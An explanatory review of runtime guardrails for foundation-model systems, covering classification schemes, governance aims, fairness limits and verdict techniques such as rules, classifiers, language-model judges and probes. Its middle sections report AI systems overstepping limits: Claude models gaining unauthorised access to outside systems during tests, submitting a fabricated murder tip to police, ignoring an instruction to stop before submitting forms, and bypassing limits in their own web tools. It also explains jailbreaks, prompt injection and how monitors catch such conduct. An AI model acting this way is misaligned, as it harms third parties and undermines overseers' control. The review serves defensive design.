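# Runtime guardrails for systems built on foundation models: classification, quality trade-offs and architecture

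## What runtime guardrails are and how they have been classified

A runtime guardrail is a software component that checks an AI application's inputs, outputs and actions while the application runs, and can stop or change them. Examples include a filter that blocks a dangerous question before it reaches a chatbot and a rule that holds an AI assistant's payment order until a person approves it.

These applications are built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Large language models are foundation models that work on text. Developers usually combine the model with other parts, such as search, databases and tools, to form a foundation-model-based system. An agent is such a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools. A chatbot that only answers questions from a company's help pages is a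 foundation-model-based system but hardly an agent.

Training a model to behave well changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while a guardrail leaves them unchanged. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly places guardrails in the last step of a model's life cycle, when people use the finished model. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' use of tools, treats training and guardrails as complementary because the checker needs no retraining and catches mistakes that a trained model still makes. The distinction applies only to the model being protected, since many guardrails contain trained models themselves, such as Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe.

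Some safety measures outside the model are not guardrails. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) reserves the term for technical controls that intervene during execution by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. By that definition, a principle such as accountability is a governance objective, and a log that an auditor reads a month later is a technical control but not a guardrail.

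In software architecture, a quality attribute is a measurable property of software beyond its basic function, such as latency, security or maintainability. For example, two guardrails may block the same messages, but one may take ten times as long or work with only one supplier's model.

### One request through a guarded chatbot

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot for their current balance, but the bank's policy (the written rules that its guardrails enforce) forbids showing balances in the chat window. This example is adapted from *Towards AI-Safety-by-Design* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The order of the checks follows *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), which describes a safety system for small language models that splits the handling of a request into four decisions: admission, routing, evidence and release.

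1. The system decides whether to admit the message. It first compares the message with patterns of known harmless requests, and a match lets it in directly. Otherwise it applies rules for known harmful requests and runs Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for attempts to manipulate the model. A hit from either rejects the message. The question about the balance passes.
2. The system chooses a handling policy. It recognises an account question, so the rule on balances applies.
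3. The system searches for documents and decides whether they give enough support for an answer. Here the search returns a help page about the bank's app and, through a careless setting, the customer's account record.
4. The language model writes a draft, which states the balance.
5. The system decides whether to release the draft. An output check finds the balance, and the customer instead receives a message pointing to the secure app.

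A guardrail's target is what it inspects, here the message in step 1 and the draft in step 5. Its verdict is its judgement of the target, and its action is what it does next. The customer in this example meant no harm, and the bank did not have to rely on the model's training to handle the request properly. A system that leaves out a check still makes the decision by default. Zhou and colleagues point out that it admits every request if it has no admission check and releases every response if it has no release check.

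### The CSIRO review and its two versions

In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (2025), Md Shamsujjoha, Qinghua Lu, Dehai Zhao and Liming Zhu classified such components from an architect's point of view. They work at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The paper's first version dates from August 2024, and they presented the final version at the International Conference on Software Architecture in Odense, Denmark, on 2 April 2025.

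Both versions rest on a systematic literature review, in which researchers set out their search terms and selection rules in a protocol so that others can repeat the process. The team searched four databases in March 2024, combining terms for foundation models with terms for guardrails, and found 1,733 papers. It removed 108 duplicates, editorials and keynotes, then 1,524 papers after reading their abstracts and conclusions and skimming the rest of the text, and then 80 that failed the inclusion criteria, which left 21. A manual search added 15, and a final cross-check reduced the total to 32.

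The date of the search matters a good deal, because 30 of the 45 published guardrails that Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sorted in *SoK* in June 2025 are dated later than March 2024. The CSIRO team did cite some later work, including GuardAgent, a June 2024 preprint that is its only reference for guardrails on an agent's context (the information an agent gathers about its situation). Despite these newer citations, the categories still come mainly from an early stage of the field.

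The first version also excluded grey literature, meaning work published outside peer review, such as reports and company documents. The team acknowledged that this literature includes considerable work on guardrails, but judged that too much of it was unreviewed. They applied the rule inconsistently. One inclusion criterion admits industry reports, and the bibliography contains a vendor's web article, a think-tank report and many preprints. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a newer review, is based on a May 2026 search with no restriction on publication type, and it considers publication status when weighing the evidence. That approach seems better suited to this field, because suppliers document much of what they deploy on their own sites. However, the newer review was done in ten days and covers only agents that produce plans or chains of actions.

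Between the two versions the team rearranged its categories.

| Part of the scheme | First version, August 2024 | Final version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations | Accuracy, privacy, security, safety, fairness, protection of intellectual property, compliance | No separate list |
| Quality attributes | Accuracy, generalizability, customizability, adaptability, traceability, portability, interoperability, interpretability | Accuracy, efficiency, privacy, security, safety, fairness, compliance, generalizability, customizability, adaptability, traceability, portability, interoperability, interpretability |
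| Design dimensions | Actions, targets, scope, rules, autonomy, modality, underlying technique | Actions, targets, rules, applicability scope, modality, underlying models |
| Reference architecture | None | Guardrails in several layers around an agent |

Among the design dimensions, scope describes whose requirements a guardrail serves, from an industry's regulations to one user's preferences. Rules may apply uniformly or depend on context, and may be fixed or adjustable. Modality is the type of data, such as text or images. The first version of the paper also included autonomy, which separated automatic guardrails from those that wait for a person. The final version drops autonomy as a dimension but keeps human intervention among the actions. One of its research questions still lists autonomy. The team has not validated its proposed reference architecture in operation.

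### Problems with the merged list

The team merged the earlier lists of seven motivations and eight quality attributes into one list of fourteen entries, because some attributes, such as security and adaptability, matter to both developers and other stakeholders. The merged list includes accuracy only once, although it was in both earlier lists, places intellectual property under compliance, and adds efficiency.

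The old division was nevertheless useful because it separated goals that a guardrail should secure for the surrounding system, such as privacy and fairness, from properties of the guardrail itself, such as portability and interoperability. An architect might use these properties to choose between two guardrails with the same goal. The distinction still matters in the final paper, whose architecture section lists accuracy, efficiency, privacy, security, safety, fairness and compliance as qualities that guardrails can ensure, and leaves out the other seven.

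Accuracy had two meanings in the first version, and only one survived the merger. As a motivation, it meant the truthfulness of the system's output, with invented facts and misinformation as the dangers. The final version keeps this meaning. As a quality attribute, it meant how precisely a guardrail identifies risks. In the bank example, the guardrail can fail by letting the balance through or by flagging harmless information. Without this second meaning, the final version has no heading for the two numbers a buyer would ask for first: the miss rate (the share of harmful cases that a guardrail lets through) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags).

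The final version defines efficiency as the agent answering quickly and avoiding endless loops, and treats guardrails as a way to achieve this. No entry covers the delay that guardrails themselves add. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023), an earlier paper from the same CSIRO group, came closer to covering it. It lists performance among the qualities to consider when designing guardrails, along with generalisability, customisability, interpretability and portability. Those last four reappear among the eight attributes of 2024, which suggests that the group already had some of its headings before it reviewed the 32 papers.

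The support for two of these headings is thin in places. Shamsujjoha and colleagues define generalizability as a guardrail's ability to work across diverse settings, but the study they cite for this tests how well an image-segmentation model, which divides images into regions, maps permafrost. For customizability, they cite a paper on adapting a segmentation model through prompts. Neither paper is about guardrails, and the review's criteria exclude studies that aren't directly relevant to guardrails. The papers may have been included because the guardrail half of the search query contained words as general as "evaluate" and "design".

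Generalizability is better supported than customizability. Its relevant references include a paper on building guardrails for language models, and Wang and colleagues independently name a lack of "universality" across models, attacks and settings as a critical limitation of existing guardrails. For customizability, the first version of the review cited ShieldLM, a safety detector designed to be customizable. The final version drops that reference from the passage and leaves only the segmentation paper and a general survey of foundation models. Customizability is a reasonable attribute to include, since an organisation with its own policy needs a guardrail it can adjust, but the review gives little evidence for it.

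Such lists also vary by project. *AgentArcEval* (2025) describes how the developers of Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals, chose seven quality attributes and guardrail types from a catalogue of eleven. Four of the seven share a name with CSIRO attributes: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency and privacy. Contestability, the user's ability to challenge a recommendation, has no counterpart among the fourteen CSIRO attributes. Attributes with the same name can also differ in meaning. In Luna, adaptability means that the agent learns from user feedback, while in the CSIRO scheme it means that the guardrail keeps up with new threats.

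### The scheme of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, set themselves a narrower problem: guardrails against jailbreaks, inputs by which a user gets a model to break its safety rules. In their formal definition a guardrail assesses some content and returns either "allow" or "block". Let P be the prompt, R the model's response and G the attacker's harmful goal. A jailbreak gets past a guardrail that reads prompts if

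Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where Judge is a classifier that decides whether the response meets the harmful goal. For a guardrail that reads responses, R replaces P in the first condition. The attacker therefore has to defeat both the guardrail and the model's own training.

They sort guardrails along six dimensions:

- the stage at which the guardrail works, which may be before, during or after the model's computation;
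- its technique, which may be fixed rules, a classifier or other statistical method, or a language model;
- its granularity, from single tokens (words or pieces of words) through whole prompts or responses to the entire conversation;
- its reactivity, either static or dynamic;
- the access it needs, and in particular whether it works with a model whose internals are closed to the customer;
- its explainability, meaning whether it gives understandable grounds for a verdict.

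Both schemes can classify the check that caught the bank balance, but their descriptions share little beyond the technique and the position at the end of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues would class it as a rule-based guardrail that runs after the model call, checks a whole response, needs no access to the model's internals and can show which rule it applied. The CSIRO scheme would class it as a guardrail that modifies the final result, works on text and enforces one organisation's hard rule to protect privacy.

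Classifying guardrails by both stage and access separates out those that read the model's internal state during computation, which the CSIRO taxonomy does not do. One example is a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. A bank that rents its model through a supplier's interface normally cannot install a probe, however well it performs, and an architect needs to know that early. CSIRO's "applicability scope" sounds similar but concerns whose requirements the guardrail serves. Wang and colleagues also have a separate evaluation framework, which measures successful attacks, added delay, extra memory and false positives, and covers most of what the CSIRO list lost when it merged.

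The targets in the CSIRO scheme include an agent's goals, plans, memory and tools, as well as other agents, whereas Wang and colleagues consider a prompt, a response or the model's internal features. The difference matters in practice because, as *AgentTrust* notes, Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete an entire file system will depend on the surrounding text, not on whether the deletion is irreversible. The CSIRO scheme also covers failures that involve no attacker, such as the bank's careless setting, and actions between "allow" and "block". A customer who asks for their own balance is not attempting a jailbreak, so the case falls outside the problem that Wang and colleagues define, even though their dimensions can describe the check.

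Their scheme is also inconsistent in places. They first define static defences as predefined and dynamic ones as adaptive, but later define static defences as those that leave the input unchanged and dynamic ones as those that alter it. A filter that adapts to new attacks but never alters the input would be dynamic under the first definition and static under the second. They are also inconsistent about granularity. Their overview table lists ShieldGemma, a family of moderation models from Google, as working on whole sessions, while their text gives it as an example of a guardrail for single prompts or responses.

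Neither taxonomy has a separate dimension for whether a guardrail can guarantee anything or for how checks depend on one another. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) addresses the first property by separating symbolic guardrails, which reason deductively, from neural ones, which rely on learned judgement. It notes that even a programmable toolkit such as NeMo Guardrails uses language-model judges when it runs. Dependence between checks affected accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' system. When they kept every check but withheld the retrieved evidence from the release decision, the accuracy of that decision fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although both taxonomies would describe the two configurations identically.

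## Why guardrails are added, and which aims can be checked at runtime

In the first version of their taxonomy, Shamsujjoha and colleagues gave seven reasons for adding guardrails, including accuracy and compliance. A guardrail can serve one of these aims only if software can detect signs of the harm in time to act. Those signs may appear in the user's message, the draft response or an agent's next action, but a few harms leave no sign within a single request.

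### The seven motivations

Accuracy here means truthful output. In 2025 a lawyer for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, admitted that an expert report in a court case contained a faulty citation. According to Fortune (2025), Claude had supplied the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, but a false title and author. Someone could have caught the error in the draft, but only by opening the link. A guardrail could fetch the linked page and compare its title and author with the citation. Claims that cite no source are harder to check. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists an alleged case of false or misleading information from May 2026 that also involves a law firm and Claude.

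Privacy fails when personal or confidential information reaches someone who should not have it. In a well-known early case, Samsung employees entered company secrets into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and Samsung then banned the tool. The harm occurred when the prompt left the company's network, so checking the chatbot's answer would have been too late. Other leaks can be seen in the model's draft answer, such as when it includes a person's address. With agents, the destination of an upload may reveal the leak. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database listed reports that OpenAI's agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to external hosts in 53 instances. A check could compare each upload's destination with a list of permitted hosts before the transfer starts.

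Security used to mean mainly protecting the system from outsiders, but it now also includes stopping an agent from breaking into other people's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Contact with a public address would have been an early sign in each case, yet Anthropic found the intrusions only afterwards, in the transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This search found no further case of similar severity.

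A runtime check can act on the same signs while the attempt is under way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Safety covers harmful content and dangerous consequences, such as a wrong medical diagnosis. Fortune (2026) reported that early in 2026 xAI's model Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. This kind of harm is visible in the image before release, and often in the request. A classifier can recognise a sexualised picture of a real person, but the picture does not show whether an adult agreed to it. A workable policy may therefore have to forbid the whole category, even though this blocks some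 images that the person shown wanted.

The standard example of unfairness is a model that screens job applications and favours certain groups. This bias appears only over many decisions, unlike a slur or a stereotype, which is visible in a single output. Shamsujjoha and colleagues write that guardrails correct such bias by adjusting the model's parameters, but that is training, which a runtime guardrail does not do.

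Intellectual property can be misused in two ways. The system may reproduce someone else's work, or other people may use the system's output without attribution or a licence. Shamsujjoha and colleagues emphasise the second harm. To limit the first, a guardrail can compare a draft with an index of protected texts and block long matches. It cannot address the use of protected works in training, which was the complaint in the court case with the faulty citation, where music publishers sued Anthropic over copyrighted lyrics. For the second, the system can attach a watermark or label when it releases the output. This helps to trace misuse but does not prevent it, because the misuse happens later and outside the system.

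Compliance means keeping to laws, regulations and industry standards, and it overlaps with the other six. Some legal duties apply to a particular action as it happens. For example, a financial firm's system can hold a transaction that departs from protocol. Other duties concern what a company does after something has gone wrong. According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the White House now requires AI companies to report and correct security incidents. A guardrail's records may help with such a report, but checking requests or actions cannot fulfil the duty.

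### Why text checks are not enough: the October 2026 website incidents

The incident in AFP's headline comes from a wider review of Claude's conduct, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The review sorts the cases into four categories. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the four intrusions described above.

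The form submissions show most clearly why a guardrail should check actions as well as text. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

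The message caused harm because it was sent to the police as a witness's statement. The same text could appear harmlessly in a crime novel, and a classifier that looks for toxic or dangerous language would probably pass it. A guardrail would have to inspect the submission, including the site that receives it.

The guardrail would also need a suitable rule. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar the model from submitting forms. A guardrail that enforced those instructions to the letter might well have let the tip through. The law does not provide a clearer rule. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give police a false report, but the statute refers to "a person", so it is unclear whether it covers a model.

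In another test, the instructions did tell Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it predicted one more confirmation page. A guardrail in the browsing tool could hold every request that sends form data to a live site until a person approves it, regardless of which page the model predicts next.

The tip landed in spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, but Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. A later review of transcripts can reveal such an action, but by then the message cannot be recalled.

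Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It has also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions, and ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the new tools blocked all the reported cases in testing. That is encouraging, but these were cases Anthropic already knew about. The result doesn't measure how often the tools would miss new kinds of unsafe action, or how often they would block ordinary forms that an agent should be free to submit.

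### From a governance aim to a control

An organisation usually starts with broader aims than "hold every form submission". *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Christopher Koch, April 2026) proposes a method for deciding which of these aims should become runtime guardrails. The method separates governance objectives, technical controls, runtime guardrails and assurance evidence, which shows whether a control exists, whether it ran and what effect it had. This matters because a company can satisfy a management standard while its agent runs without any effective control.

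The method has five steps. First, the organisation extracts the objective from a standard or from its own policy. Second, it rewrites the objective as a tuple, a fixed list of seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

In this notation, a is whoever acts, x the kind of action, r the resource or outside effect at stake, φ the condition, δ the decision, ε the evidence to keep and o the accountable person or department. Koch gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company and needs human approval for purchases above €5,000. Here a is the purchasing agent, x is placing an order, r is the company's money, φ is an amount above €5,000 and δ is to escalate to a person. ε is a record of the approval with the requester's identity and the time, and o might be the procurement department.

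In the third step, the organisation scores how well the control suits runtime enforcement. In the fourth, it assigns the control to one or more layers of responsibility: governance, design, runtime or assurance. These layers are different from the stacked guardrails in a later section. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. In the fifth step, the organisation decides what evidence the control must produce and who owns it.

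Step two is useful even for an organisation that ignores the rest, because it reveals missing decisions before anyone writes code. For example, the aim "be fair to suppliers" does not specify φ or δ, so someone must still define them. The later discussion of policy ownership covers who should do this.

### Three aims under the rubric

The third step uses a rubric with six criteria. The table applies them to a spending limit, leakage of personal data and equal treatment of groups.

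| Criterion | Runtime enforcement suits the aim when | Spending limit | Leakage of personal data | Equal treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | Before the order goes out | Before the data leaves | Each rejection hurts at once, but the disparity emerges later |
| Observability before the action | Software can read the necessary facts | The order states the amount | The data and destination are visible, but the recipient's right to the data may not be | One case does not contain the facts |
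| Determinacy of the rule | The policy is a crisp rule | Yes | Yes for fixed formats, less so for free text | Only after someone has chosen a measure |
| Need for judgement | Little | Little | Some | A great deal |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Varies with the supplier | Almost impossible to undo | Varies; an employer can reopen some decisions |
| Clarity of evidence | Logs tie the outcome to the control | An approval record | A log of releases and blocks | Aggregate figures only |

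The spending limit is a strong candidate, and Koch rates it high, but the policy has to specify whether the threshold applies to single payments or to the value of the whole contract. A subscription at €500 a month, for example, costs €6,000 over a year. If the threshold applies to the whole contract, the guardrail needs the contract's length as well as the amount in the order. Once the company has decided this, the guardrail only has to compare two numbers.

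Koch's case study includes no rule on personal data, and the criteria conflict for such a rule. Early intervention matters more than it does for the spending limit, because nobody can take back a message that a stranger has read. But it is harder to judge whether the rule has been broken. A check can find an account number by its format, but whether disclosing it is a leak depends on who is asking. Some disclosures contain no recognisable item, as when a few harmless details together identify a patient. The rubric has no weights for resolving such conflicts between criteria. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and has not yet tested the method on working systems.

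A sensible response is to divide the aim between a runtime rule and a human reviewer. The rule can stop account numbers from going to anyone the system has not identified as the account's owner, and the reviewer can check doubtful messages. Koch also argues that guardrails work best when the design has already limited what an agent can reach. In the bank example, the surest protection would have been to keep account records out of the chatbot's search. Dividing the aim may reduce a broad requirement to a misleading rule of thumb, a risk Koch lists among the things to evaluate. For example, blocking only account numbers would not protect a customer who mentioned an illness.

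Koch's text requires that the organisation can tolerate the intervention in its operations, a condition his rubric omits. This condition can be decisive. For example, a person can approve the occasional order above €5,000, but could hardly approve every chatbot reply that contains a name.

### Why one case cannot show equal treatment

Koch gives fair supplier ranking a low rating because "fair" is too open-ended to turn into a fixed check before an action. But a precise definition would not be enough either. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applications and settles on a simple measure: the model should pass the same share of applicants from group A and group B. In symbols,

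P(pass | A) = P(pass | B).

Suppose one system passes 30% of applicants from each of two groups, while another passes 30% of group A and 10% of group B. Both reject the same application from group B. A guardrail that receives only this application and its rejection has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same verdict on whether the system treats the groups equally, and that verdict will be wrong for one of the systems. A better classifier would not help, because the missing information is in the other applicants' results.

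The rejection is weak evidence even in a statistical sense. It has a probability of 70% under the first system and 90% under the second, so it barely favours either explanation. The gap between the groups becomes measurable only as cases accumulate. With n applicants in each group and observed pass rates p_A and p_B, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

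√[(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n].

If the second system has screened ten applicants from each group and passed three from A and one from B, the gap is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 17, so chance could easily have produced it. With 200 applicants in each group, the same rates give a standard error of about 4 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Smaller gaps need more data. For a difference between 30% and 25% to be twice its standard error, each group needs about 640 applicants, which is more than many employers see in a year.

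A single case can reveal unfairness, for example when a rejection letter gives the applicant's nationality as the reason, but it cannot establish that groups fare equally. A guardrail can test one application by changing the applicant's name or another sign of group membership and running the model again. A changed decision is a warning, although some models give different answers to the same input anyway. But the test only checks whether that sign affects the decision. A model may ignore names completely and still reject one group more often because it penalises career breaks, which are more common in that group.

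A guardrail could also keep a running count and raise an alarm when the gap grows too large. It would then be assessing many cases together, and it would need data on each applicant's group, which employers often do not record. Acting on the alarm is also awkward, because if the guardrail reverses the next rejection from group B, it decides that application by group membership. It could instead pause all decisions until someone has examined the model, which is close to an audit with an automatic trigger.

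Choosing a measure also requires judgement. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are qualified. A screener that makes no mistakes passes 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so it violates the equal-rates measure. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject qualified people or pass unqualified ones. An employer might prefer to compare error rates, but it may not learn who was qualified until months later, and may never learn this about the people it rejected.

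Koch therefore relies on the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions to keep rankings fair. While the system runs, software still has to record each decision with its inputs so that auditors can later count the outcomes and replay doubtful cases.

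## How a guardrail reaches a verdict

Software can check an order against a €5,000 limit in one line of code, but it needs a trained model to judge whether a chemistry answer would help someone build a weapon. Techniques differ in their inputs, what they compute and how they tend to fail. Most first produce a score, and the guardrail flags the target if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator.

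### Fixed rules and pattern matching

A fixed rule checks text, or a field such as an amount or a web address, against a condition written in advance. It returns a match or no match, and a log can record which rule matched.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example wants to stop its chatbot from disclosing account numbers. A rule searches each draft for strings in the format of an IBAN (international bank account number), which begins with two letters for the country and two check digits. In each match, it moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. About one in 97 random strings in the right format pass this test, so the rule rarely mistakes an order code for an account number.

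The rule is very reliable at this one job, but it misses any leak that contains no account number. Rules about wording also cause false alarms. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent guardrail from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, pairs each type of risky request with a similar harmless one. One harmless example begins "Please ignore my previous question", because the user wants to change the subject. Similar words often appear in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that a model reads and follows as if they came from its user. A rule against those words would also block the harmless request.

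### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a harmful request in words that no rule's author thought of. It runs the text once through a neural network and returns a probability for each label. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which checked the customer's message in the bank example, is small for a language model, with about 300 million parameters, and doesn't explain its score.

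Such classifiers tend to fail on text unlike their training examples. The Ant Group team adapted 3,435 requests from five public collections of attacks on agents and tested Llama Prompt Guard 2 on them. About 94% of the requests it flagged were harmful (its precision), but it caught only 25% of the harmful requests (its recall).

Part of this gap comes from the test's scope. Meta built the classifier to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks in eight languages, while the test covers 133 languages and includes other risks, such as requests that waste computing power. The result is therefore a poor measure of how well the classifier does its intended job, but it suggests that a classifier of this kind may not be enough to protect an agent on its own.

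### Judges with fixed categories or a supplied policy

A language-model judge receives the target with instructions and a list of categories or rules, and generates its verdict as text. Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, established the approach with a fixed list of harm categories. Its successor Llama Guard 3 has 14, including violent crimes, hate and sexual content. A fixed list lets the developer train and test the judge on the same categories, but it cannot contain every customer's rules. For example, a bank's ban on showing customers their balances in a chat window fits none of the usual harm categories.

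Newer judges take the policy as an input at run time, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy text, without retraining the model. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists it as a pair of open-weight reasoning models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *CourtGuard* (2026) tests the smaller model with a detailed safety policy in the developer's part of the input, and the user's prompt and the response under review in the user's part. The model returns its reasoning and its final answer separately.

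Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a newer judge for text and images, defines the task as a function:

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

Here x is the content, P is the list of active rules, y is "safe" or "unsafe", z is an optional written explanation and c is the rule that the content breaks. In its most thorough mode, the judge marks each rule in turn as hit, not hit or not applicable. The content is unsafe if any rule is hit and safe otherwise. The judge may therefore pass something plainly dangerous if the operator's policy does not mention it. An operator who writes a policy about account balances still needs rules on violence and self-harm, or a second guardrail that covers them.

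A model may not follow a policy added to its prompt. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), the judge Qwen3Guard-Gen keeps to its fixed categories even when it receives a policy. The Ant Group team attributes this to training in which the same content always has the same label, since a model can then learn the label and ignore the rule. The team's training data therefore pairs the same content with different policies. For instance, an unsafe sample becomes safe when an exemption is added to the rule, and a harmless sample becomes unsafe when the rule is widened.

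With this training, SingGuard's thorough mode reached 74% accuracy when the rules changed at run time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model for text and images. It was still wrong in about a quarter of cases, so an operator should test each new policy on examples before relying on it.

Some judges combine the two approaches. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model with a built-in list of categories, from drug crimes to commercial secrets, and an optional policy that can adjust or add to them. A company can keep the standard categories and write only the rules specific to its business. The judge in *AdaGuard* has to identify every rule that the content breaks, which gives the operator more information than a single label does.

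### Judges with and without written reasoning

A judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. The reasoning gives a reviewer something to check, but generating the extra tokens takes longer and costs more.

The two modes of SingGuard-NSFA can be compared fairly directly because they use the same underlying model. One writes an analysis before its verdict, and the other only produces scores. In the largest version, the modes differed little at separating safe from unsafe requests on the team's main test, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 97.0% with reasoning and 96.4% without. The gap was wider for identifying the kind of risk, at 91.5% against 87.4%. This suggests that written reasoning is more useful for explaining or sorting flagged cases than for deciding whether to flag them.

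Reasoning can even make a judge less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning raised accuracy but could lower recall at the threshold settings that matter most in use. Average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms should compare how many harmful cases each version catches at a threshold that keeps false alarms that low.

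SingGuard has a hybrid mode that writes reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain. It first generates "safe" or "unsafe" and calculates its confidence in that word:

s = p(chosen word) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)]

If the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, s is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The judge would stop there at a threshold of 0.85 but go on to check the rules in writing at 0.95. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, since a confident mistake never reaches the slower check.

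The Ant Group team warns that the quick verdict can also distort the reasoning that follows it, because the model may justify its first word instead of checking the policy independently. To weaken this effect, the team used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. They excluded the first word from the updates and rewarded the final answer, so the model could earn the reward by correcting its first verdict.

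Other developers try to keep the benefits of reasoning without generating it for every request. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a judge on written reasoning, but at runtime the judge returns only the user's intent, the category and the verdict. The judge in *RealGuard* (2026) reasons in internal vectors, lists of numbers that no one can read directly, and a separate decoder produces a short explanation on request. This saves time on routine cases, but the explanation an auditor reads may not accurately show how the judge reached its verdict.

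All judges are also vulnerable because the material they assess may contain instructions aimed at them. SingGuard-NSFA marks the boundaries of untrusted content so that the judge treats it as data, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Probes

A probe reads the protected model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. Its simplest form is

p = sigmoid(W · a + b)

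where a is the list of activations at one token, W is a list of learned weights of the same length and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and then adds b. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Anthropic developed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe gives a new score at every token, so it can stop a response before the model has finished writing it. Scoring this often also increases the risk of a false alarm, since a single misleading token could end a harmless response.

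The team therefore averages the totals over a window of 16 tokens during training. Suppose one token in the window has a total of 8 and the other fifteen have −2. That token alone would give a probability above 0.999, but the average is (8 − 30) / 16 = −1.375, which gives about 0.20. A harmful passage is likely to raise the totals of many neighbouring tokens, so its average stays high. In deployment the team uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new total into a running value and gives older totals less and less weight. The system then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 totals.

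Another difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared opening, because one of the two exchanges is labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the positions where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The probe is then barely penalised for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily penalised for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

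Probes are cheap because the protected model has already computed the activations. For a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Each activation needs one multiplication and one addition, so the cost per token is

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations.

A separate classifier has to process the text itself. By the usual approximation, it needs two operations per parameter for each token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. Even if the protected model had twice as many layers, each twice as wide, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, less than a five-thousandth of the classifier's total.

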